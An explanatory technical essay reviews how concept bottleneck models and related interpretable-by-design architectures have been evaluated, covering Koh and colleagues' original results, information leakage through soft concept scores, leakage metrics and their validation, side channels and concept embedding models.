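# Independent scrutiny of interpretable-by-design architectures such as concept bottleneck models

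## What these architectures promise and what counts as an independent test

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through layers of arithmetic whose intermediate values usually mean nothing to a human reader. Most attempts to explain such a network begin after training. Developers of interpretable-by-design architectures instead choose the structure or the training so that people can read the internal steps directly. One large family, concept bottleneck models (CBMs), predicts human-named concepts from the input and then derives the answer from those concepts. Researchers on language models have tried other designs, including SoLU, an activation function meant to give each neuron a single meaning, and weight-sparse transformers, whose training removes most connections in the hope of leaving small, readable circuits. The first evidence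 for each design came from the people who built it, and it may not hold up when others test the design or when the builders return to it later.

### A bird classifier with three concepts

For example, a classifier might have to tell apart the scarlet tanager, the northern cardinal and the American crow. Its developers could pick black wings, red belly and crest as the concepts. A male tanager has black wings and a red belly but no crest. A male cardinal has a red belly and a crest, and a crow has only the black wings.

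A CBM for this task has two parts. The concept encoder, written g, takes the photograph x and outputs one number per concept, the concept score. The label predictor, written f, takes those three scores and nothing else, and outputs a species. The whole prediction is therefore f(g(x)). Suppose g gives a tanager in deep shade 0.9 for black wings, 0.2 for red belly and 0.1 for crest. From these scores f outputs "crow". A person who reads the scores can find the error, set the red-belly score to 1 and let f recompute, and the answer changes to "tanager". Such a replacement is an intervention. (Scores like 0.9 are soft; rounding them to 0 or 1 makes them hard.)

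Researchers built similar models for faces and animals around 2009, before the design had its current name, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design with modern networks and compared three ways of training it. All three need examples labeled with both species and concepts.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the species from the true concept labels. For a tanager, f learns from the clean values 1, 1, 0, although in use it will receive something like 0.9, 0.2, 0.1.
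- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to the usual errors of g.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where the loss is a measure of error and λ is a number the developers choose. As λ shrinks to zero the model becomes an ordinary network; as λ grows without limit it approaches sequential training.

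Under joint training, errors in predicting the species can change the concept scores. This tends to improve accuracy, but it also makes leakage possible, where a concept's score contains information that the concept's true value does not.

### The original evidence

Koh and colleagues promised that people could use a model's concepts both to understand its decisions and to correct them. In their main example, a radiologist grading knee arthritis with the model's help could check whether a severe grade rested on a narrow joint space, or enter a bone spur that the model had missed and see the grade change. They cautioned that an intervention changes a value inside the model, so its effect is not evidence of what causes arthritis in a patient.

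Their knee task used 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients. The model had to predict ten concepts, such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs at particular places, and then use them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The data included eighteen such features, but the team dropped eight that were almost always absent after finding that they were hard to learn and lowered accuracy. The task is a favourable case for a CBM because radiologists use these features to assign the grade.

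For the bird task, Koh and colleagues used CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise had labeled the photographs for 312 attributes, and their labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. They acknowledged that the resulting labels ignore hidden body parts and differences of sex and age. The vote matters beyond their paper because CUB is now the principal benchmark for CBMs, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), which separates these by-class labels from the original by-instance ones.

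The table gives the errors Koh and colleagues reported on held-out data. The knee error is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly how far off a typical prediction is, and the bird error is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
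| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and two of the three CBMs did slightly better than the ordinary network. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than six under the other schemes, so the paper's word "comparable" is a little generous. The concept figures for the ordinary network come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen internal values to find out what information they contain. Since most attributes are absent from most birds, the raw error rate makes both the CBMs and the probe look better than they are. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reporting an absence, was 0.92 for the CBMs and 0.77 for the probe, so training on the concepts did improve concept prediction.

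On the knee X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one category of place for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network's error reached 62.7%, against 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues called this a toy experiment and did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

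The most distinctive evidence came from interventions, in which an oracle, a procedure that looks up the true value in the dataset, supplied every correction. No radiologist or birder took part. For knees, the team fixed the order of corrections in advance, starting with the concept that had helped most on validation data. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related attributes together (all the wing colours at once, for instance) in random order, and saw a large gain only after correcting several groups. They plotted the gains for birds but gave no figures for them in the text.

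On birds, interventions improved accuracy for every CBM except the joint model, which was the most accurate before correction. The team suspected that the problem was how they entered corrections. In that model f received raw scores on no fixed scale, so they set each corrected score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. When they retrained the joint model to pass probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. The most accurate CBM was therefore not the one that responded best to correction. On knees, a joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. Replacing the label predictor with a linear one also weakened interventions, although accuracy beforehand was about the same, and the team could not explain why. They concluded that task accuracy and concept accuracy are not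 enough to tell how well interventions will work.

They also acknowledged that the bird results are optimistic, because the experiment assumed that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. A firm claim about radiologists, they wrote, would need "more careful human studies". Later accounts can omit these caveats. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the knee improvement to domain experts who edited the model's predictions. Radiologists had labelled the X-rays, but nobody had observed a radiologist working with the model.

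### Neurons and superposition

The designs for language models face a different difficulty, since an ordinary language model comes with no list of concepts to train on. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced SoLU, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. An activation is the value a unit takes on a given input. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of a layer whose arithmetic singles out individual coordinates, which gives some reason to expect each one to mean something by itself.

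A single neuron often does not stand for a single feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, such as one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons have been observed, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they occur. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes some interference, which does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. If the hypothesis is right, most features have no neuron to themselves, and forcing each neuron to have one meaning removes something that helps the network perform.

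Concept labels also change what can count as evidence. Developers can compare a CBM's scores with these labels, but for an unlabelled neuron, somebody has to look at the inputs that activate it and judge whether they have anything in common.

### Proxies in place of a measure

There is no agreed measure of interpretability for either kind of design. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and complained that the field's evaluations largely relied on knowing it when one sees it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) still cites them to say that there is little consensus.

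Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to actual use. In application-grounded tests, experts perform the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with a system's help. Human-grounded tests also involve people but simplify the task; a participant might see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded tests use a formal proxy metric instead of people. These cost the least, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them suitable for classes of model already validated in tests with people, for methods that are not yet mature, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Kim is also an author of *Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose evidence is all functionally grounded. That is defensible for a first paper on a design, but it becomes a problem if later papers treat the proxies as settled.

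The proxies have become standard for CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three: task fidelity (whether the final answers are right), concept fidelity (whether the concept scores are right) and intervenability (whether the answers improve as someone supplies more of the true concept values). Intervenability comes closest to testing whether the model uses its concepts, since a model could output excellent concept scores and ignore them when producing its answers. But a researcher can compute all three without showing the model to anyone.

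Developers evaluate newer designs with new proxies. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe a language model from their company, Guide Labs, that routes each prediction through a layer of concepts. They measure how reliably the layer detects concepts that annotators marked in the text, how narrowly each concept favours particular output words, how independent the concept layer is of the remaining information, and how much better a probe detects concepts from that layer than from the remainder. All four measures are sensible, but the developers chose them, and it is an assumption that any of them is linked to a person's understanding.

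### Degrees of independence

Independent scrutiny means a test of an architecture's claimed interpretability that nobody designed to support the claim. One reason to want it is that researchers' comparisons appear to favor their own new methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed papers on classification methods and found 43 that introduced a new method and compared it with others on real data. None reported that the new method did worse. Of twelve papers that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) followed the same pairs of methods from paper to paper. The newer method came out ahead in 94.7% of comparisons (18 of 19) when its own authors ran them, and in 64.3% when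 others did. Both studies measure performance, and the second covers one small area of genetics, so the percentages do not transfer to interpretability. But the same causes plausibly apply, since authors choose datasets and metrics that suit their method, tune it on them, and look harder for bugs when it performs badly. Interpretability also has no agreed measure, which gives authors more freedom to choose a favorable one.

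Scrutiny comes in degrees. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, rank plain repetition by the original team lowest because it shows only that the result was not a fluke of one run. But developers can change the test, and a finding against their own earlier claim deserves a good deal of weight. Elhage and colleagues did something like this when they added a note to the SoLU paper saying they had grown more pessimistic about its measure of interpretability.

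Replication by another team is a stronger test. In the scheme of Desai and colleagues, outsiders may reuse the original code, write their own, vary the implementation, or test the same hypothesis with a new experimental design, and the evidence gets stronger in roughly that order. Much of the later testing uses the bird data, perhaps partly because Koh and colleagues released their code and an executable version of the bird experiments, whereas researchers must apply for the knee data.

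An audit by people with no rival architecture comes closest to what Boulesteix and colleagues call a neutral study. They ask that the comparison be the paper's main purpose, that its authors be reasonably neutral, and that they choose methods, data and criteria rationally. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, add that the team should be about equally experienced with every method tested. An audit can also study the people a CBM is supposed to help instead of relying on the developers' proxies, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) does.

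Much criticism of CBMs comes instead from researchers who propose a replacement. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, retests an existing CBM and offers its own variant. Such researchers have no stake in defending the older model, and Buchka and colleagues count a paper of this kind as neutral between the earlier methods it compares. But these researchers benefit if the older model has a fault that theirs fixes, and Boulesteix and colleagues warn that competing methods tend to get less care in such papers and may look worse than they are. A paper can be right about the older model's fault even if it overstates its own model's advantage. Defenders of CBMs have interests too. Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues that some leakage is benign, is also the lead author of earlier work on concept embedding models. This CBM variant represents each concept by a vector, which leaves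 more room for extra information than a single number does.

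## How concept scores carry information they should not

Even a single concept score can leak information, meaning that it can carry more than the concept's true value does. Suppose a CBM whose only concept is "crest" is applied to four equally common species that all have a crest (northern cardinal, blue jay, tufted titmouse and cedar waxwing). It gives every cardinal a score of 0.6, every jay 0.7, every titmouse 0.8 and every waxwing 0.9. All four scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The true value is the same for every bird, so it carries 0 bits of information about the species. But each score belongs to only one species, so the score carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about the species, all of them leaked.

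A label predictor could classify all four species correctly from this score. A reader of the explanation learns that the bird has a crest, which is true but cannot be why the model predicted "titmouse".

Researchers usually define leakage through mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the two forms of leakage in current use. Task leakage means that the representation contains more information about the label than the true value does, so I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true value of the first does. If black wings and red bellies tend to occur together, the score for wings may legitimately contain some information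 about bellies, and only information beyond what the true value for wings provides counts as leakage. Researchers have to estimate these quantities for real models.

### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training rewards leakage directly. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both features, so the true concept values cannot separate them. The concept encoder can still score fur slightly above tail for cats and the reverse for dogs, and the label predictor can use that difference to tell them apart.

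As a hypothetical example, suppose the encoder could score both concepts 0.99 for every animal. Lowering one score to 0.98 raises the concept loss (here the negative logarithm of the score) by about 0.01. If the label predictor can amplify this small difference, the loss on the cat-or-dog question falls from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to almost zero. Under joint training, leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 68.

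Soft concept scores can leak information about the label even under sequential training, in which the encoder learns the concepts before the label is used. Margeloiu and colleagues, who reported leakage under joint training in 2021, recommended keeping the task out of the encoder's training. But a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "present" and "absent". Training pushes images to the correct side of that boundary but does not place them all at the same distance from it. A tanager in full sun may lie far from the boundary for "red belly" and a tanager in shade close to it, and the distance can also vary with pose, background or species. A label predictor trained on these scores learns whatever pattern in the distances helps it predict the label.

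Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, demonstrated this with a two-dimensional example. They placed four clusters of points at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The upper two clusters had the concept and the lower two did not, while the labels alternated from bottom to top, so the concept did not help predict the label. An encoder trained only on the concept drew a line between the upper and lower pairs. The cluster at −2 was further from that line than the cluster at −1 and got a lower score, so the two remained distinguishable even though both lacked the concept. A simple classifier predicted 85.6% of the labels correctly from the soft scores and 49.5% from rounded scores.

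Under independent training, the scores contain the same extra information, but the label predictor is not trained on them, so it cannot learn to use that information. This protection lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Odd and even digits without useful concepts

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues at Harvard, 2021) reports the main experiment on sequential training. The team used a CBM to predict whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The team removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Neither concept was present in any image, so their true values carried no information about the answer, and a model that used only those values would be right 50% of the time.

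Mahinpei and colleagues trained the encoder on the concepts, froze it, and then trained the label predictor on its scores, which reached 69% accuracy. The encoder could keep its loss low by outputting values near zero for every image, but the small differences between these values varied with the shapes of the digits. The researchers traced these differences to the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. The scores for "4" and "5" correlated with this component at −0.72 and −0.67, and a model that received only this component classified digits as odd or even with 86% accuracy.

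Lockhart and colleagues, at J.P. Morgan, ran the task with their own code and a different label predictor and got a similar result, 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones, averaged over ten runs. They give the missing digits as 3 and 4, so it was not an exact repeat. They had a remedy to promote, but the leak had now appeared in two separately built models.

A second test by Mahinpei and colleagues used concepts that were relevant but incomplete. Their artificial data had two input features, three mutually exclusive concepts and a label that the concepts did not fully determine. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The sequential CBM reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. When the team changed only the encoder's output function, so that scores stayed between 0 and 1, the CBM's accuracy dropped to 89.5%. How well a set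 of concepts appears to explain a label can therefore depend on an engineering choice that has nothing to do with the concepts. The team gives the example of Parkinson's disease, where a model's score for "increased tremors" may be highly predictive even if actual tremors are barely related to the disease in that data.

The datasets are tiny, and the parity task is deliberately extreme. The experiments show that sequential training permits leakage, but they don't show how much to expect in a model trained on X-rays or bird photos.

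### Concepts that mean nothing

Because the digits 4 and 5 are somewhat related to odd and even, Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no meaning. They split the space of possible images in two at random and defined a "concept" as lying on one side of the split. The task was again to tell odd from even, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. A network with access to the raw pixels reached 99% accuracy.

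| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts, from 3.4 to 14.1 percentage points. The hard column rises for a different reason. Its values were the true ones, so by definition they leaked nothing, but a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no facts about an image still narrow down which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that hard concepts also encode more than intended, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) repeats the point. This is a fair warning about long lists of irrelevant concepts, but it stretches "leakage" to cover information that the concepts really do carry.

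Many recent CBMs make this worse by computing both the concept scores and the label linearly. They multiply the d outputs of a pretrained image network by one matrix to get k concept scores, then multiply those scores by a second matrix to get the label, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that even if the first matrix is random and untrained, the second can approximate any linear classifier built directly on the image network, with an expected error that shrinks as k grows and reaches zero once k is at least d. With enough concepts, such a model therefore has no bottleneck, regardless of how its scores are named.

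In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested CBMs with meaningless concepts on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A linear CBM stayed above 85% accuracy when its "concepts" were random strings of letters, and also when they were words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. The team then added a non-linear step to the concept encoder, after which nonsense concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Since the non-linear model scores 85.5% with sensible concepts, it would still get roughly 60% with nonsense ones, compared with 1% for guessing. The change removes the algebraic shortcut but leaves a lot of leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say that their final models need further checks for it.

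### Spare units and decorrelated concepts

If a model leaks because its concepts are incomplete, developers might give it somewhere else to put the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by adding an unsupervised unit, with no assigned concept, to the bottleneck, so that joint training determined what it encoded. Their data had three independent concepts, each present half the time, and the label was positive when at least two were present.

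A model given the true values of only two of these three concepts cannot exceed 75% accuracy. Half the time the two values agree, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third concept, and the model can do no better than chance. A CBM with just those two concepts scored above 90% at every setting of λ up to 0.1. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives the limit as 83%, which makes the leakage look smaller than it was, but the team's own network trained on the two true values got 75%.

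To find where the model encoded the missing concept, the team measured how well each unit predicted it using the AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher value than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the two-concept model, the units for the known concepts predicted the missing one with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Adding the spare unit lowered these to 0.68 and 0.69. Even in a model with labels for all three concepts, they were 0.64 and 0.66. The spare unit seems to have taken up some of the leaked information, but the named units still carried some of it.

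Mahinpei and colleagues also report that the spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, because its AUC averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 across runs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because training does not fix the direction of an unlabeled unit. An AUC near 0 means that the unit tracks the concept almost perfectly in reverse, which is just as useful to the label predictor. If the direction differs between runs, the average AUC can be near 0.5 even when the unit has learned the concept in every run.

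The last design they tested was concept whitening, an alternative that lines up directions inside a network with chosen concepts and removes the correlations between directions. They deliberately picked a run that passed the design's own purity checks. A small network given the output of any one direction could still identify any of three digit concepts with over 95% accuracy. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Another is that the purity score reduces each direction to a single number, while the layer outputs a whole map of values. In the same run, two concepts that mattered equally to the label got weights of 0.874 and 0.056, so the weights were badly misleading as a measure of importance.

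### Hard scores

Rounding removes most of the room for leakage. A hard score can leak only through its mistakes, because one that is always right is identical to the true value. In the crest example, rounding turns all four scores into 1, so the 2 bits are lost.

Rounding concept scores also discards information about the model's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for every example of one label and obvious for every example of the other. A CBM with hard scores got 51.9% accuracy because those scores could not represent uncertainty. They then ran the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each output, and passed on the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the parity task stayed at chance, as it should. They describe the averaged scores as free of leaked information. By the formal definition,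 though, the 95.2% is itself task leakage, because the true concept in that dataset does not predict the label. Whether a model's uncertainty should count as leakage depends partly on what the definition is meant to exclude.

Havasi and colleagues tried to make hard CBMs as accurate as soft ones. Their hard model fits the label predictor to true concept values. To classify an image, it draws 200 sets of present-or-absent values according to the encoder's probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. They attributed the lower accuracy of hard CBMs to incomplete sets of concepts and to encoders that predict each concept separately. For example, if an encoder gives fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each, separate draws will produce an animal with both a quarter of the time, although no such animal exists.

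For the second problem, they used an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier values into account. They tested it on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, where the model had to predict a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". They used rules to derive these concepts from the patients' vital signs. In the table, "All concepts right" means that the model predicted every concept correctly for a given example.

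| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

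The joint model with the smallest λ in the table almost never got all of a bird's concepts right but still identified the species 82.1% of the time. Models using plain hard concept scores performed worse than the best soft model, by 3.2 percentage points on birds and 1.4 on the hospital task. The autoregressive version was one point worse than the best soft model on birds and slightly better on the hospital task.

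Two features of the bird experiment favor the hard models. Havasi and colleagues gave them a two-layer label predictor and gave the soft models a linear one, so some of the difference in label accuracy may not come from leakage. They also used the by-class labels, which assign the same 112 values to every bird of a species, so predicting all 112 correctly is close to recognizing the species. An encoder that receives its earlier predictions as input may therefore do well by identifying a species and filling in the remaining values to match. The nearly equal figures of 81.4% and 81.7% are consistent with this. On the hospital task, where all models had the same kind of label predictor, the gains were only two or three points.

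The accuracy also required more computation. According to the team's reported times, the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as a soft model on the bird data and seven times as long on the hospital records. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) recounts that later work by Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoids the slow step of predicting concepts one after another by modeling them all jointly.

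### Side channels

To supply information that the named concepts lack, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no units (20 for the hospital task, 100 for birds) that learn it from the data. Unlike the spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tested, the side channel sits beside hard concepts, which can carry little leaked information. A small additional network can estimate the side channel's values from the concepts alone, so a user can turn the channel off and get an answer based only on the concepts.

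The team trained models on part of the concept list to test the channel's contribution. The hard model matched the accuracy of a leaky joint model with the channel on, but fell back to the accuracy of a hard model trained without one when the channel was off. The team also defined a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), where X is the input and C now stands for all the named concepts together. The score equals 1 when the concepts contain all the information the input provides about the label, and a low score indicates that important concepts are missing.

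With a side channel, the unexplained information is still in the model, but no longer in a score labeled "fur". This helps readers interpret the concepts more than it helps them understand why the model gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as a direct route for leakage. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that a label predictor could ignore the concepts and rely entirely on the channel. They measured how often a model's answer stays the same when the channel is off, and found that leading designs trained only for accuracy depend on it heavily. Adding a penalty for that dependence reduced it but lowered accuracy somewhat.

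### Predicting a concept and encoding only that concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these failures follow from the CBM training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for predicting the concept but does not penalize it for containing other information.

In information theory, a representation is sufficient for a concept if it keeps everything the input reveals about that concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing more. Minimality can be written as I(Ĉ; X | C) = 0, which means that the score gives no further information about the image to someone who already knows the concept's true value. The crest score is sufficient, since it always rounds to the right answer, but it is far from minimal, because a person who knows that the bird has a crest can still read the species from the score. Ordinary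 CBM training aims only at sufficiency, and concept accuracy tests only for sufficiency.

To limit this extra information, the Minimal CBM adds a penalty based on the information bottleneck, a method for compressing a representation while keeping what is relevant to a chosen target. Each score's target is its own concept. In effect, the penalty pulls the scores of all images that share a concept value towards a common value, so cardinals and waxwings would end up with the same score for "crest".

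Perfect minimality may be the wrong goal for photographs, however. If a branch hides the bird's belly, the score for "red belly" should be somewhere in the middle to reflect the uncertainty. But that score also carries information about the image beyond the belly's true color, so any score that reflects uncertainty fails the minimality test.

Almudévar and colleagues criticize concept bottleneck models while proposing a rival, as does *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, which reports that a similar penalty both reduced leakage and raised accuracy. Both gains are possible when the concepts are complete. When they are incomplete, any accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow must come from leaked information or a side channel, so a remedy that stops the leak must give up that accuracy. The diagnosis is better supported than the remedies, because leakage follows from the training objective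 and Mahinpei and colleagues, who offered no new architecture, had demonstrated it four years earlier. The title of Almudévar and colleagues' paper does overstate the problem, since having only a few scores restricts what reaches the label predictor, though much less than the scores' names suggest. With one random soft concept, a model reached only 59% on a task where the pixels allowed 99%.

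## How leakage is measured and where the measures fail

Most measures of leakage rely on mutual information, which builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it, so the entropy of the label, H(Y), is 2 bits. The mutual information between A and B is I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), where H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains after learning A. It is zero only when A and B are independent. It also captures patterns that correlation can miss, such as a score that is in the middle for one label and at either extreme for the other.

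### Scores for the two forms of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned task leakage and inter-concept leakage into scores meant to run from 0 to 1. Their concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Y) / H(Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y) / H(Y))

where Cᵢ is the concept's true value, Ĉᵢ the predicted one and Y the label. In the earlier crest example, the score carries 2 bits about the species, the true value none, and H(Y) is 2 bits, so CTL is 1, the maximum. A negative difference means that the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula counts it as zero. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

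The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ)))

and a model's ICL is the average over all pairs. The second term subtracts the legitimate overlap between the true values. ICL compares two predictions with each other, so it can rise when neither score contains anything about the other concept. Two scores that both drift with the brightness of the photograph would have this effect.

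Because of the normalization, CTL values from different datasets are not comparable. One leaked bit adds 1.0 to a concept's CTL on a task with two equally common classes, but only 0.13 on a task with 200 equally common species. For ICL, the square root in the normalization guarantees a maximum of 1 only if the scores are discrete. Soft scores are continuous, and the usual entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.

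Parisini and colleagues estimate these quantities with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which uses the distances between each example and its three nearest neighbors. Roughly speaking, the estimate is high if photographs with nearly the same crest score usually show the same species. To allow for error, the team calls one model leakier than another only if both scores are higher with high statistical confidence, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other is lower, their criterion does not rank the two models.

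### Checking the scores against interventions

Parisini and colleagues validated the scores against another sign of leakage. They trained a new label predictor on the true concept values and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own label predictor after an oracle had corrected every concept. A large gap suggests that the model's label predictor relied on information the true values lack.

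They first compared pairs of CBMs that looked alike on the usual measures. In one pair, trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, both models had 100% concept and task accuracy. After full correction, one matched the fresh predictor and the other was 67 percentage points worse. In two further pairs the gaps were 30 and 14 points. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model every time. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others. It varied too much between repeated runs to identify the leakier model. It was also well above zero for hard CBMs, while CTL and ICL were close to zero.

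The team then trained many soft CBMs on eight datasets, varying λ, the weight on the concept loss. CTL correlated with the gap on all eight, with correlations ranging from 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 on one set of 3D shapes. On CUB, the correlation was 0.72. ICL's correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and were statistically significant on five datasets. CTL outperformed the older score on every dataset, but the older score correlated slightly better than ICL on three. Parisini and colleagues' claim that their scores outperform the older one on every dataset is therefore true only of CTL.

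A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so on the skin data CTL is a weak guide to how a model will respond to correction. The response to correction is also an imperfect benchmark. According to the team, a poor response always indicates leakage in a CBM, but a good response does not rule it out. Because λ affects both leakage and the response to correction, some of the agreement may come from λ rather than from a close link between the two.

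The scores may still help explain why a linear label predictor weakened interventions, which Koh and colleagues could not account for. Parisini and colleagues found that when the label was a non-linear function of the concepts, models with a linear label predictor had more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, apparently because the encoder made up for what the predictor could not express.

### Concept embedding models

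In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues presented CEMs as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and uses them to predict the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻. For a tanager in shade, p for "red belly" might be 0.2, so the mixture is mostly v⁻. If a person corrects the concept by setting p to 1, the label predictor receives v⁺ instead. During training, the model randomly replaces some probabilities with the true values to learn to respond to such corrections.

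The model computes both vectors from the photograph, so the v⁺ of a tanager can differ from the v⁺ of a cardinal. The vector for "red belly" can therefore carry information about the species even after a correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported that CEMs were at least competitive with ordinary networks in accuracy and gained more from interventions than standard CBMs did. They expected the vectors to preserve more information about the image than single numbers can, and considered this an advantage. To test whether the vectors still represented their concepts, they grouped images with similar vectors and checked whether each group agreed on the concept's true value. Like concept accuracy, this test does not penalize extra information. On CUB, where all birds of a species share the same concept labels, a vector that encoded only the species would pass once the groups were small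 enough.

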